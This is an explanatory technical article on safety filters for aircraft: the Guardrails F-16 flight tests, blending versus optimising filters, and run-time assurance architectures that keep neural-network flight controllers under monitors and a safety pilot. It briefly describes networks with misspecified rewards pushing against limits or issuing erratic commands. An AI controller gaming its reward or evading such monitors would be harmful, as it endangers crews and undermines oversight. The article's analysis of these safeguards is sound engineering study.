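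Chen and colleagues prove that this problem always has a solution if the aircraft starts in the safe set, even though one condition has become dozens. Suppose the simulation predicts that the aircraft will be 80 m above the floor at five seconds past noon. If the aircraft now flies the backup for a tenth of a second, a new simulation gives the same 80 m for the same moment, because the aircraft is still on the predicted path. The predicted margin has not changed, so the condition holds. The new simulation ends a tenth of a second later, but its end point is still in the backup set. The backup's command is therefore always a valid solution, and the filter can look for another that is closer to the pilot's command.

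The method also removes the need for extra layers. A change in load factor alters the whole predicted path, including its lowest point, so under mild assumptions the command appears in the first derivative of the margin.

The drawback is the amount of computation. To check a command, the filter has to compute how a small change in the present state would shift every later point on the path. With *n* state variables, each of the *n* quantities at a later point can depend on each of the *n* quantities now, which gives *n*² sensitivities. The filter must step these forward in time along with the *n* equations for the path itself. For the eight-variable aircraft model, that means 8 + 64 = 72 equations at every update before the filter can start on the optimisation. A model with 16 variables would need 272.

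The quality of the result still depends on the backup controller. *Using Finite-Time Control to Synthesize Dynamic Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) presents one that reaches its end state in a fixed time. Its sensitivities have explicit formulas, which removes much of the computation.

Uncertainty is harder to handle. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) lets the filter estimate unknown properties of the aircraft in flight and tightens the conditions to allow for estimation errors. But it does not yet prove that a solution exists under control limits, and that guarantee was the main reason for using a backup CBF.

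### Searching for a single number

van Wijk and colleagues reduce the work by restricting the answer. Their filter considers only blends of the pilot's command and the backup's, and looks for the smallest backup share λ that meets every condition. The conditions are linear in the command, so at each point *i* on the simulated path they take the form

*a*<sub>*i*</sub> + *c*<sub>*i*</sub>λ ≥ 0.

Here *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the amount by which the pilot's command meets the condition, negative if it falls short, and *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is the improvement from switching entirely to the backup. The answer is

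λ = the largest value of −*a*<sub>*i*</sub>/*c*<sub>*i*</sub> among the points where *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is positive, or 0 if none of these values is positive.

Suppose the pilot's command falls short by 1 at one point and by 3 at another, and the backup would add 4 at the first and 6 at the second. Then λ must be at least 0.25 for the first point and 0.5 for the second, so the filter uses 0.5. The formula always gives a usable command, because λ = 1 is the backup itself, and a mixture of two commands within the control limits is also within them.

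The filter also needs fewer sensitivities. It computes only how the path would shift if the aircraft followed the pilot's command for an instant and how it would shift under the backup's command, rather than its response to every possible change. That takes 3*n* equations, or 24 for the aircraft instead of 72.

The method was tested in a simulation of an aircraft flying at 200 m/s whose primary controller kept steering for a point far beyond a boundary. The backup was a level turn at 45 degrees of bank. At that speed, the turn has a radius of about 4.1 km, so an aircraft flying straight at the boundary has to start turning more than 4 km away. The filter kept the aircraft inside and let it fly smoothly along the boundary, as the full backup CBF did. A simpler filter that set λ by a fixed formula also kept it inside, but the aircraft rocked from side to side as λ jumped between 0 and 1.

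Because the filter can only mix the pilot's and backup's commands, using one λ for both roll rate and load factor, it cannot take the backup's roll while leaving the pilot's pull unchanged. Separate values would allow this, but the simple formula would no longer work and the filter would need a solver again. According to the paper, certification requirements may rule out solving large optimisation problems in flight, and on that basis the loss of flexibility seems reasonable. So far, the evidence for the method comes from simulation. The filter that flew on the X-62A set λ by a fixed formula, without computing sensitivities.

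## Blending pilot and backup commands: the F-16 flight tests

Guardrails, the filter that Singletary and colleagues flew on a modified F-16 in September 2024, sets the backup controller's share of the command using a single number, *h*<sub>I</sub>, which is the smallest margin the aircraft would have if the backup manoeuvre began now. The share grows as the margin shrinks, so the filter doesn't need to solve an optimisation problem or switch suddenly to the backup controller.

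### From margin to command

With *d* for the pilot's command and *b* for the backup's, the filter sends

*u* = (1 − λ)*d* + λ*b*, where λ = e<sup>−β max{0, *h*<sub>I</sub>}</sup>.

The designer chooses β, a positive number that sets how close to the limit the backup takes over. The maximum in the exponent holds λ at 1 if the margin becomes negative.

Suppose β is 3 and the aircraft is near an altitude floor. The pilot pushes the nose down, commanding 0 g, while the backup command is 2 g.

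| Margin *h*<sub>I</sub> | Backup's share λ | Command sent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 g |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.45 g |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 1.5 g |
| 0 | 1 | 2 g |

The pilot and the backup have equal shares when *h*<sub>I</sub> is 0.69/β, or 0.23 in this example. The backup's share is 1% when *h*<sub>I</sub> is 4.6/β, or about 1.5. Doubling β halves both values, so the filter acts later and more sharply.

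The exponential never reaches zero, so the filter alters every command. At a margin of 2, the change in this example is 0.005 g, which no pilot would feel. Near the limit, however, the filter can weaken a command that would take the aircraft to safety, because λ depends only on the aircraft's state, not on the pilot's command. If the pilot pulls 3 g to climb away from the floor when the margin is 0.1, the filter passes on about 2.3 g. A filter that selects the nearest safe command would not change that pull.

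### Why the blend needs no gradients

The safety proof has three steps:

1. The margin *h*<sub>I</sub> changes continuously as the aircraft flies, so the aircraft cannot leave the safe set without *h*<sub>I</sub> first falling to zero.
2. When *h*<sub>I</sub> is zero, λ is e<sup>0</sup> = 1, and the command is exactly the backup's.
3. The backup keeps the aircraft in the safe set from any state in that set, including those on its edge.

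Any Lipschitz continuous function that equals 1 at zero margin could replace the exponential. The pilot's command must also be Lipschitz continuous as a function of the aircraft's state, although it may jump from one moment to the next. A program that jumps between manoeuvres when the state crosses a threshold would not qualify. Without this condition, the equations could allow more than one path for an aircraft on the edge of the safe set, and the proof would not rule out a path that leads outside.

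The blending filter uses the value of *h*<sub>I</sub> but not its slope, so it only has to step forward the eight equations of the simulated path and then evaluate one exponential. A backup CBF uses the slope to work out how quickly each possible command would reduce the margin, so it has to step forward 72 equations for an eight-variable aircraft. The proof for the blending filter guarantees that the aircraft stays inside the safe set, but not that it flies smoothly near the edge.

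Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, developed this exponential blend for drones. Their filter ran on a 10-gram microcontroller and kept a human-piloted drone inside a box-shaped region of airspace at more than 100 km/h. A backup CBF would typically have needed a desktop-class processor to run fast enough. On a simulated inverted pendulum, the blend took about a tenth as long to compute as the backup CBF.

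The drone's backup was to stop and hover, but an aeroplane needs a backup manoeuvre that keeps it moving and a model that can predict where that manoeuvre will take it.

### The X-62A VISTA

VISTA (Variable In-Flight Simulation Test Aircraft) is a two-seat F-16 whose computers can make it handle like a different aeroplane. The US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California has operated it since 2001. According to the base's *NF-16D VISTA becomes X-62A*, almost a thousand students and staff have used it, among other things to practise flying aircraft with dangerously poor handling. The Air Force renamed it the X-62A in 2021, during an upgrade that prepared it for autonomous flight.

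The upgrade added Lockheed Martin's System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation, which lets outside software fly the aircraft. This is the module that converts Guardrails' load-factor commands into pitch rates.

Putting a new control system on an ordinary aircraft can take years. In AFRL's *Modified NF-16 helps accelerate tactical autonomy development*, Christopher Cotting, the school's research director, says that it takes a few months on VISTA and that engineers can modify the software overnight after a day's flying. This suits a filter such as Guardrails, because engineers must tune several of its parameters by hand.

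VISTA also has its own, much older safety filter. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controls, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that when the system trips, "you have to almost take a breath for a second", because at first the situation still seems to be getting worse.

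The safety trips made it reasonable to let pilots deliberately try to exceed the limits that Guardrails was enforcing, because an error in Guardrails would probably have ended the test without endangering the aircraft.

### The model inside the filter

Guardrails predicts the backup manoeuvre with eight equations, one for each variable in the aircraft's state. In the table, φ is the bank angle, θ the pitch angle (positive with the nose up), ψ the heading, *V* the airspeed, *n* the load factor, *P* the roll rate and *g* the acceleration due to gravity.

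| Variable | Rate of change |
|---|---|
| Bank angle φ | *P* + (*ng*/*V*) sin φ tan θ |
| Pitch angle θ | (*g*/*V*)(*n* cos φ − cos θ) |
| Heading ψ | *ng* sin φ / (*V* cos θ) |
| Position north | *V* cos θ cos ψ |
| Position east | *V* cos θ sin ψ |
| Altitude | *V* sin θ |
| Roll rate *P* | (commanded roll rate − *P*)/τ<sub>P</sub> |
| Load factor *n* | (commanded load factor − *n*)/τ<sub>n</sub> |

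The last two lines describe a *first-order lag*. When the command changes, the aircraft makes about 63% of the change within one time constant τ, then approaches the commanded value more and more slowly.

The model treats the aircraft as a point that always moves in the direction its nose points, so the angle of attack and sideslip are zero. It leaves out wind, and it has no equation for airspeed because Guardrails does not control the throttle. Singletary and colleagues argue that such a simple model is good enough, and cite work in which filters based on even simpler models kept drones, four-legged robots and hopping robots safe. That work makes their approach plausible, but the proof for Guardrails applies only to an aircraft that obeys the eight equations.

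### A level turn as the way out

The backup manoeuvre is a level turn of up to 180 degrees, in whichever direction is shorter. An aircraft heading straight for an airspace boundary ends up flying straight away from it. Because the turn is level, it also keeps the aircraft between the airspace's floor and ceiling.

In a steady level turn, the load factor is 1/cos φ, so the heading equation gives a turn rate of (*g*/*V*) tan φ. At 200 m/s, the turns are as follows:

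| Bank angle | Load factor | Turn radius | Time for 180 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 1.4 g | 4.1 km | 64 s |
| 60° | 2 g | 2.4 km | 37 s |
| 75° | 3.9 g | 1.1 km | 17 s |

The filter counts the backup as successful only if the turn is complete by the end of the simulation. With a 60-degree bank, it would therefore have to simulate at least 37 seconds of flight, plus the time to roll into the turn. By comparison, a wings-level pull-up out of a dive takes only a few seconds. Errors in wind and airspeed have more time to build up over the longer prediction.

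Singletary and colleagues leave out the exact control law but give one that could produce similar results. It rolls the aircraft towards a chosen bank angle and reduces the bank as the turn nears completion. For the load factor, it commands

(1/cos φ)[1 + *K*<sub>H</sub>(*H*\* − *H*) − *K*<sub>θ</sub>θ],

where *H* is the altitude, *H*\* the altitude to hold, and *K*<sub>H</sub> and *K*<sub>θ</sub> are gains. The first term supports the aircraft in the turn. The second pulls harder if the aircraft is too low, and the third pulls harder if the nose is down. The team tuned the backup in simulation and then asked pilots how it felt.

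The manoeuvre assumes that the aircraft is banked less than 90 degrees. Guardrails in this form would not cover a case like that of the F-22 pilot over Alaska, who had rolled to 135 degrees when automatic ground collision avoidance recovered his aircraft.

### The load-factor test

The team flew 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024 and described six of the tests in detail. In the simplest test, Guardrails had to keep the load factor between 0.2 and 4 g while the pilot pulled back hard and commanded far more than 4 g.

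The filter clamped the command at 4 g, as a fighter's ordinary limiter would, and the blend played no part in this. In the model, clamping the command is enough because a first-order lag approaches the commanded value without passing it. The real aircraft passed it by a fraction of a g because its response is more complicated than the model's.

Designers could prevent the overshoot by clamping the command slightly inside the limit, for example at 3.8 g if the overshoot never exceeded 0.2 g, but the pilot would then lose 0.2 g in every sustained turn. Alternatively, they could model the response in more detail and have the filter predict load factor, as it does altitude. Singletary and colleagues clamped the command at the limit itself because this made the design much simpler. A brief overshoot is harmless at limits this low, but they would need the margin if the limit were the strength of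 the wing.

### The floor and the ceiling

For the altitude test, the team set a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet. The aircraft started just under 21,000 feet. The pilot climbed and kept trying to fly above the ceiling, then descended and tried to fly below the floor.

The aircraft stayed between the two limits throughout. λ rose near each limit but never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. About 100 seconds into the test, λ quickly fell to zero when the pilot lowered the nose to leave the ceiling. It also fell quickly just before 300 seconds, when the pilot climbed away from the floor.

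The team set four aims for this test. Guardrails clearly met two by respecting the limits and leaving the pilot partial control. A third aim was to restrict motion only towards the limits. The quick fall in λ is evidence that Guardrails met this aim, but the formula implies that the filter still diluted the pilot's command in the first moments of each departure.

The evidence is weakest for the remaining aim, which was to change the load factor gradually enough that the pilot would feel nothing abrupt. Between about 250 and 300 seconds, while the pilot was pushing against the floor, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as λ rose and fell. The filter also began to intervene relatively far above the floor, which limited the pilot in airspace that was still safe.

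### The airspace boundary

A *geofence* is an invisible boundary around a permitted block of airspace. The filter measured the margin to it as a time, because the same distance leaves less time at a higher speed. An aircraft 2,000 m from the boundary has 10 seconds left if it is closing at 200 m/s, and 20 seconds at 100 m/s.

The pilot flew straight at the boundary, and λ rose as the aircraft approached. After about 25 seconds, the filter's commands began to differ strongly from the pilot's. The aircraft banked and turned until it was flying parallel to the boundary. From about 35 to 60 seconds, the pilot commanded aggressive rolls towards the forbidden side. The filter passed on only small roll rates, and the aircraft held its course.

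During those 25 seconds λ was close to 1, so the pilot had almost no influence on the aircraft. Guardrails left the pilot partial control at the altitude limits, but hardly any at the boundary.

Singletary, Swann and colleagues had pointed out this drawback when they compared the blend with an optimising filter. Near an edge, the backup's share is large whether the pilot wants to cross the edge or fly along it, so the blend restricts both. A filter that uses the slope of the margin can distinguish the two and allow quick motion along the edge. They considered this difference unimportant for keeping a drone in a box but important for avoiding obstacles in a race.

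### Several limits together

In the next test, the pilot climbed to just under 22,000 feet, then descended towards the boundary with the nose about five degrees down, so that the aircraft would reach the boundary and the floor at about the same time. The filter began to intervene at about 100 seconds. It banked to about 60 degrees, away from the boundary, and commanded between 1 and 3 g to keep the aircraft above the floor. The pilot took over and disengaged the filter at about 140 seconds, which ended the test.

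At 60 degrees of bank, only half of the lift acts upwards, so the aircraft needs 2 g to hold its altitude. A 3 g command leaves half a g to stop a descent. An aircraft descending at five degrees and 200 m/s loses about 17 m of altitude every second, and half a g can stop the descent within about 31 m. The test therefore shows that one manoeuvre can satisfy two limits at once, but only in a gentle descent. In a steep dive, the pull-up would leave much less lift for the turn.

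The final two tests added the load-factor limits. The first of them went as follows.

| Approximate time | Event |
|---|---|
| 100 s | The aircraft is descending from 22,000 feet towards the boundary. λ begins to rise, and the filter gradually banks the aircraft to 75 degrees and turns it parallel to the boundary. |
| 120–150 s | The pilot tries to bank towards the boundary, and the filter prevents it. |
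| 150 s | The pilot flies away from the boundary and regains control. |
| After 150 s | The pilot banks 75 degrees the other way, turns hard towards the boundary and lowers the nose. |
| 180 s | The filter intervenes again. The aircraft reaches the floor, the pilot pulls up hard, and the filter allows the pull but limits it to 4 g. |

This test was harder because the limits interfere with each other. At 75 degrees of bank, an aircraft needs 3.9 g just to hold its altitude. The 4 g limit leaves only about 0.04 g of upward acceleration to stop a descent, so a sinking aircraft has to reduce its bank before it can pull up effectively. Reducing the bank widens the turn, which may carry the aircraft over the boundary. The filter kept the aircraft within both position limits, but the pilot was also pulling up at the floor, so the test does not show whether Guardrails would have stopped that descent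 against a pilot who kept pushing.

In the last test, the pilot spent ten minutes repeatedly trying to break the limits. The aircraft stayed above the floor and inside the boundary each time, even when the filter had to roll it opposite to the pilot's command. The measured load factor again slightly overshot its limits.

### Lost speed

The aircraft lost speed rapidly during some of the tests. Hard turns are one likely cause, because the drag from producing lift grows with the square of the load factor. At 4 g, this drag is 16 times what it is in level flight at the same speed. Singletary and colleagues suggest that limits on angle of attack and pitch angle might help prevent the loss of speed.

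The filter cannot predict this, because its model has no equation for airspeed. Near an airspace boundary, the error can be harmless or even helpful, since a slower aircraft turns more tightly at the same bank angle. But the wing's maximum lift is proportional to the square of its airspeed, so an aircraft that could pull at most 4 g can pull only about 2 g after losing 30% of its speed. It could not then hold altitude in a 75-degree bank, although the model would still predict a level turn. A filter for everyday use would need to include airspeed in its predictions or keep the aircraft fast enough for the backup to work.

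### Pilot authority against smooth limiting

The bobbing near the floor follows from sharing control. To hold its altitude with wings level, an aircraft needs 1 g. If the pilot pushes down with a command *d* and the backup pulls up with a command *b*, the two balance when

λ = (1 − *d*)/(*b* − *d*).

When the pilot commands 0 g and the backup commands 2 g, λ is 0.5, which corresponds to a margin of 0.23 if β is 3. If the pilot pushes harder, to −1 g, λ has to rise to 0.67, which happens at a margin of 0.14. With a gentler push, to 0.5 g, the margin is 0.37. The pilot can therefore still choose how close to the floor to fly.

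This works only if the backup pushes the aircraft away from the limit. If it commanded only 1 g, the aircraft would keep sinking until λ reached 1 at the edge of the safe set. For the same reason, Singletary, Swann and colleagues stress that a drone's backup must move it away from the boundary. With their earlier version of the method, the drone tended to get stuck there when the model was inaccurate or a disturbance was large.

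A balance point does not guarantee that the aircraft will settle at it. van Wijk and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an object that moves along a line and must not cross a boundary. The primary controller always accelerates it towards the boundary at 1, and the backup always brakes at 1, so the blended acceleration towards the boundary is 1 − 2λ. The two cancel when λ is 0.5. Let *s* be the distance to the boundary and *s*<sub>0</sub> = 0.69/β the distance at which they cancel. When the object is moving slowly, *h*<sub>I</sub> is almost equal to *s*, and the acceleration away from the boundary is approximately

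−β(*s* − *s*<sub>0</sub>).

A weight on a frictionless spring follows the same equation. It moves back and forth past its balance point with a period of 2π/√β. In their simulation, the blended controller oscillated this way at the boundary, but the full backup CBF did not.

Resistance to motion would damp the swings. The margin shrinks when the object approaches faster, because braking takes more room, but this effect is tiny at low speeds because braking distance depends on the square of the speed. Any lag between command and response makes the swings worse. Adding a small first-order lag with time constant τ to the example makes small swings grow at a rate of about τβ/2, so a larger β is less stable.

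The F-16's load factor lags behind the command. Its backup probably supplied some damping, since a control law like the published one pulls harder when the nose is down than when it is up. That damping may be why the oscillation stayed mild.

Singletary and colleagues describe two ways to reduce it. The filter could cut the pilot's share more strongly near the limit, so that the backup flies almost alone there, or the backup manoeuvre could be more aggressive. They used neither because they gave high priority to leaving the pilot adequate control near the limits.

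Changing β alone cannot fix both the oscillation and the early activation near the floor. A smaller β gives the backup a larger share at every distance, which calms the oscillation in the simple example but starts the intervention earlier. Raising β delays the intervention but makes the oscillation faster and less stable. The team suggest changing the shape of the blending function or improving the backup, for example by making the bank angle depend on the distance to the boundary. Van Wijk and colleagues later proposed a filter that calculates the smallest sufficient λ. It removed the oscillation in simulation but needs the slopes that Guardrails was designed to avoid.

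Optimising filters can also oscillate. In the pendulum comparison, Singletary, Swann and colleagues raised the gains so that both filters let the pendulum approach its limit quickly. The optimising filter then oscillated near the limit because of numerical instability, while the blend remained smooth. The results of such comparisons depend heavily on each filter's tuning and the primary controller's objective.

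How much authority the filter should leave also depends on whether a pilot or a program is flying. A conscious pilot near the floor may have a good reason to want some control, but if a faulty program keeps commanding a descent, its remaining share of the command only drives the oscillation. A filter for such a program could reasonably give the backup almost full control much sooner.

### What counted as success

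Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate on the 14 test points and write that the filter satisfied the prescribed limits in all tests, though they acknowledge that the load factor overshot its limits. The altitude and airspace results are stronger. The aircraft stayed within those limits in every test they describe, even though the pilot was trying to break them and the model left out wind, changes in speed and much of the aircraft's response.

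The early activation probably contributed to this. A filter that intervenes earlier than necessary leaves a margin for errors in its model. If engineers tune Guardrails to intervene later, they will reduce that margin, and the 2024 results will not be good evidence for the retuned filter. Even for the filter as flown, 14 successes only loosely bound its failure rate.

The pilots also did not fly the same attacks with a switching or optimising filter, so the flights show that blending can work on a fighter but not that it works better than the alternatives.

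A human pilot issued the commands in every test, so the flights provide no evidence of how Guardrails would handle an AI controller. However, DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, had already flown several AI programs on the same aircraft with a safety pilot aboard.

Two of the four authors have a commercial interest in the method. Andrew Singletary is the chief executive and co-founder of 3Laws, a robotics safety company, and The Robot Report's *3Laws on robot safety and the evolution of bipedal locomotion* (2024) identifies Aaron Ames as another co-founder. The company's main product is software that oversees autonomous machines such as warehouse robots and drones, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). The authors report the overshoots, oscillation and lost speed themselves, and the Test Pilot School took part in the flights, but the results would be more convincing if engineers with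 no stake in the company analyzed the flight data.

The school has since tested safety limits for autonomous software on the same aircraft. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports that the HAVE HOLIDAYS programme put another company's autonomous agent on the X-62A in April 2026 and tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to stop autonomous vehicles from breaking limits set by users. Kohler does not say what method these rules use or give any results.

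## AI flight controllers behind a filter

A filter such as Guardrails receives different commands when a neural network replaces the pilot. Engineers often train flight networks by *reinforcement learning*, in which the network interacts with a simulator thousands to millions of times and an algorithm adjusts it to increase a numerical reward based on the results. This produces a *policy*, a rule that turns the aircraft's state into a command. If the reward leaves out a danger, training doesn't teach the network to avoid it.

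### Commands that no pilot would give

Pilots have reason to hold back in a hard turn because they feel the load and want to get home. A neural network trained with a reward for closing quickly on another aircraft may command 9 g whenever that saves a second. A filter can easily prevent this if it limits load factor. Problems are more likely with quantities that the filter's designers left unlimited because no pilot would abuse them.

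Suppose a network's command alternates between 1 and 3 g every twentieth of a second, and the aircraft's load factor follows with a time constant of half a second. The load factor then swings by only about 0.1 g around 2 g. A filter with a 4 g limit passes every command, but the actuators reverse direction 20 times a second. Some part of the system has to monitor how fast the control surfaces move to catch this.

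The proof behind Guardrails also requires the primary controller to be Lipschitz continuous, which limits how sharply its commands can change with its inputs. Neural networks built from the usual smooth or piecewise-linear units meet this condition, but the limit can be so high that a small sensor error changes the command completely.

The longest pilot attack on Guardrails lasted ten minutes, but a network doesn't tire, and one with a badly chosen reward could push against a limit for the whole flight. Suppose a filter fails once in 10,000 interventions. It would let through one accident every 100 million flight hours with a pilot who needs it once in 10,000 hours, but one every 1,000 hours with a network that needs it ten times an hour. A good record with pilots is therefore weak evidence that a filter will be safe with a network that needs it often.

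### Six parts and who can override whom

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues worked out what else such an aircraft needs. They analysed a hypothetical flight test, Have Leash, in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. The wingman would be either the X-62A or a Learjet that the company Calspan has modified for similar research. A control barrier function filter would keep the wingman clear of the lead and inside the permitted airspace.

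| Part | What it does | Whose commands it can override |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Requests pitch, roll, speed and yaw | Nobody's |
| Safety filter | Sends on the nearest command that respects the separation and airspace limits | The network's |
| Envelope monitor | Watches quantities such as angle of attack, sideslip and control surface rates | The network's and the filter's, by switching to the safety pilot |
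| Control selector | Connects either the filter or the safety pilot to the aircraft | The filter's, if its signal fails |
| Safety pilot | Watches the flight with hands ready on a parallel set of controls | Those of every automatic part |
| Test engineer | Chooses test points, adjusts settings, and turns the network and filter on and off | The network's and the filter's, by turning them off |

The envelope monitor is the aircraft's existing set of safety trips. The test conductor on the ground and the pilot of the lead aircraft can also stop the test, but only by radio.

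The safety pilot has final authority. The pilot's stick commands go straight to the selector, but the order to start using them goes through the monitor, so a faulty monitor could prevent the pilot from taking over. Hobbs and colleagues list this among the unsafe cases and require the monitor to default to pilot control when it has a fault. They also want two to four redundant paths for the pilot's commands.

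Once the pilot has control, the filter no longer protects the aircraft, because it sits only on the network's path. This arrangement is the reverse of Auto GCAS, which overrides the pilot, and it works badly if the pilot is unconscious. The analysis includes the risk that a network could stay within every limit and still wear the pilot out with hard manoeuvres. Its mitigation is for pilots to check their health before the flight and end the test early if they suspect a problem. That won't help a pilot who passes out without warning, as the student over Arizona did. An automatic recovery system as a backup to the safety pilot would cover this case.

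### Hazards in the links

Analysts use *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* to find accidents that can happen even when no component breaks. They draw every command and all feedback as links between two parts of the system. For each link, they ask what happens if the signal is missing, wrong for the situation, too early or late, or too long or short. They then describe how each problem could arise and write a requirement to prevent it.

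The team linked these failures to six hazards. The aircraft could come too close to another aircraft or the ground, go out of control, leave its airspace, or manoeuvre hard enough to hurt the pilot or damage itself. It could also lose the test data or fail to carry out the planned test. The last two injure nobody directly, but they require another flight, which carries the same risks. Some of the failures are as follows.

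| Link | What could go wrong | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Network to filter | The network falls out of step with the filter | All parts use the same clock |
| Filter to selector | The filter works from a false position report | It compares each input with past values and the aircraft's limits, and alerts the pilot |
| Filter to selector | The filter sends a speed in feet per second, but the selector expects knots | Both use one agreed format |
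| Filter to selector | The calculation takes too long and the command arrives late | The filter must finish well within each time step |
| Selector to aircraft | The filter sends nothing | The selector switches to the safety pilot |
| Monitor to selector | Noise near a limit ends the test needlessly | The network and filter stay inside the limits even with noise |
| Monitor to pilot | A wrong status display leaves the pilot unsure who is flying | The pilot and crew follow a contingency plan |

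These mistakes can happen even when the network makes no strange decision. For example, if a command of 844 feet per second (about 500 knots) were read as 844 knots, the aircraft would try to fly 69% too fast. A proof that the filter's formula is correct does not cover such mistakes.

Under one proposed safeguard, the filter would keep applying the network's last command if the network stopped sending new ones. This is sensible for a single missed message but could cause trouble in a longer outage. If the last command was a roll rate of 30 degrees per second, the aircraft would roll through 90 degrees in three seconds, and the filter would intervene only if that threatened the separation or airspace limits. The rule needs a time limit, after which the aircraft levels its wings or the pilot takes over.

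The filter's limits must also fall within the monitor's. If the filter pulled 5 g to avoid the lead aircraft and the monitor tripped at 4.5 g, the monitor would disconnect the filter in the middle of the escape and return control to the pilot with the aircraft on a collision course. Hobbs and colleagues require the filter to operate within the monitor's limits but don't specify how much margin it needs.

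Even a filter that works perfectly could steer the aircraft into danger. The wingman can lose control if it lingers in the lead aircraft's *jet wash*, the disturbed air behind it. The filter has no model of jet wash, so a turn that keeps the wingman inside its airspace could take it straight into the wash. The team treats jet wash as a *soft* constraint, which training should teach the network to respect but the filter does not enforce. The network should keep the wingman at least 50 feet from the path the lead has flown in the past minute. Under another soft constraint, it should close on the lead at less than 10 feet per second when the two are between 100 and 300 feet apart. If the network or the filter breaks one of these constraints, the safety pilot decides whether to intervene.

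The filter also has to start from a safe state. The crew may need to change the airspace boundary during the flight, which could leave the aircraft outside its safe set before the filter can act. The analysis therefore requires a check of new boundaries before they reach the filter, and assumes that the safety pilot is flying during the change.

This list of possible failures doesn't include estimates of how often they would occur. Hobbs and colleagues leave the acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms to the designers, and describe their requirements as early research. They also assume daylight, good weather, two aircraft and a planned flight. I think the most important result in their tables is that the safety pilot is the fallback for sensor faults, filter faults, jet wash and unexpected traffic, so taking the pilot out of the aircraft would remove the last safeguard against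 all four.

### What has bounded AI in flight

The first AI dogfights also relied on automatic trips and a safety pilot. In the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, AI algorithms flew the X-62A at close range against a human-piloted F-16. These flights took place in 2023 and 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE*. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the safety pilots could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights.

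That is encouraging, but it counts only the pilots' interventions. How often the automatic trips disconnected the AI would be a better measure of how well it kept within limits. The sample is also small. Fox Business' *Air Force confirms first successful AI dogfight* reports 21 test flights, during which the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights with identical software, the true rate of pilot interventions could have been as high as 13% per flight. The teams changed nearly 5,000 lines per flight on average, so the flights were hardly repeated trials of one controller.

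The rapid changes show why engineers want protection that is independent of the AI. Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* describes the aircraft's unmodified safety systems as the ultimate protection during AI tests, alongside a safety pilot who is always aboard. In May 2024 the Air Force was confident enough to fly its civilian head, Frank Kendall, in the aircraft. Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reports that the AI flew at more than 550 miles per hour while pursuing another jet.

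In April 2026, AI agents on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to find and intercept other aircraft. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. The HAVE HOLIDAYS tests of the same month are the closest so far to flying an AI behind a purpose-built filter, but they add little evidence because their results have not been published.

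AI has since moved to ordinary F-16s. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying one of several fighters converted under a programme called VENOM. The pilot uses a switch to change between human and AI control, and DARPA presents this switch as what keeps the experiments safe. The conversion leaves the jet's core software unchanged, so the F-16's normal limiter presumably still applies to the AI's commands. The limiter would restrict load factor and angle of attack, but it would not keep the aircraft away from other traffic or an airspace boundary.

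Two European projects also kept a pilot aboard. In 2025, Saab flew an AI agent from the German defence company Helsing on its Gripen E fighter. TU Delft has tested reinforcement-learning control on its Cessna Citation, a business jet converted for research. The Delft work includes controllers that adapt online, adjusting themselves during flight. Earlier test results may no longer apply once such a controller has changed, which strengthens the case for a filter whose proof does not depend on the primary controller.

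The evidence for filters that correct a network's commands comes more from simulation than from flight. In the VISTA simulation by Molnar and colleagues, the network behind the filter was trained only to hold a given altitude, heading and speed with the wings level. The simulated aircraft flew towards another aircraft because its route led there. A network trained to win dogfights would be a much harder test for the filter.

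### Taxiing with a network that sees badly

Taxiing is an easier place to start, because an aircraft on the ground can stop. In Cofer (2020), *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, the avionics company Collins Aerospace presents a system for a taxiing problem set by Boeing. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and the aircraft steers by that estimate. Conventional software estimates the same distance in three other ways:

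- **GPS:** the preferred monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time.
- **Computer vision:** a conventional program looks for the painted line. It takes over if GPS is missing or less accurate, and its estimates also correct the GPS position.
- **Inertial sensors:** the last resort adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best recent estimate.

The order reflects how quickly the errors grow. A constant velocity error of 0.05 m/s puts the GPS estimate off by 3 m after a minute. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² puts the inertial estimate off by only half a metre after ten seconds but by 18 m after a minute, so inertial sensors can cover a short gap but not a long taxi.

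If the aircraft is likely to stray too far, the system commands it to slow down or halt. Slowing down first avoids many needless stops on the runway. With braking of 2 m/s², an aircraft needs 25 m to stop from 10 m/s but only about 6 m from 5 m/s. If it is pointing 5 degrees off the centreline, it drifts about 2.2 m sideways when stopping from 10 m/s and about 0.5 m when stopping from 5 m/s. Slowing also gives the network time to improve its estimate. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data and helps decide when the aircraft may resume normal taxiing.

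The Collins team deliberately trained networks badly to provoke failures. They trained one network only on morning images and tested it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. In both demonstrations, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no rates of missed deviations or unnecessary stops, so the demonstrations show that the design can catch a bad network, but not how reliably.

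Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build monitors and a backup that are simpler to verify than the network. If conventional software could do the network's whole job, nobody would need the network. Taxiing avoids this problem because the monitors only have to be accurate enough to stop the aircraft in time. In the air, the backup has to keep flying the aircraft, so the Collins design for a later problem, avoiding other aircraft, includes a conventional avoidance function as an alternative to the network's manoeuvre.

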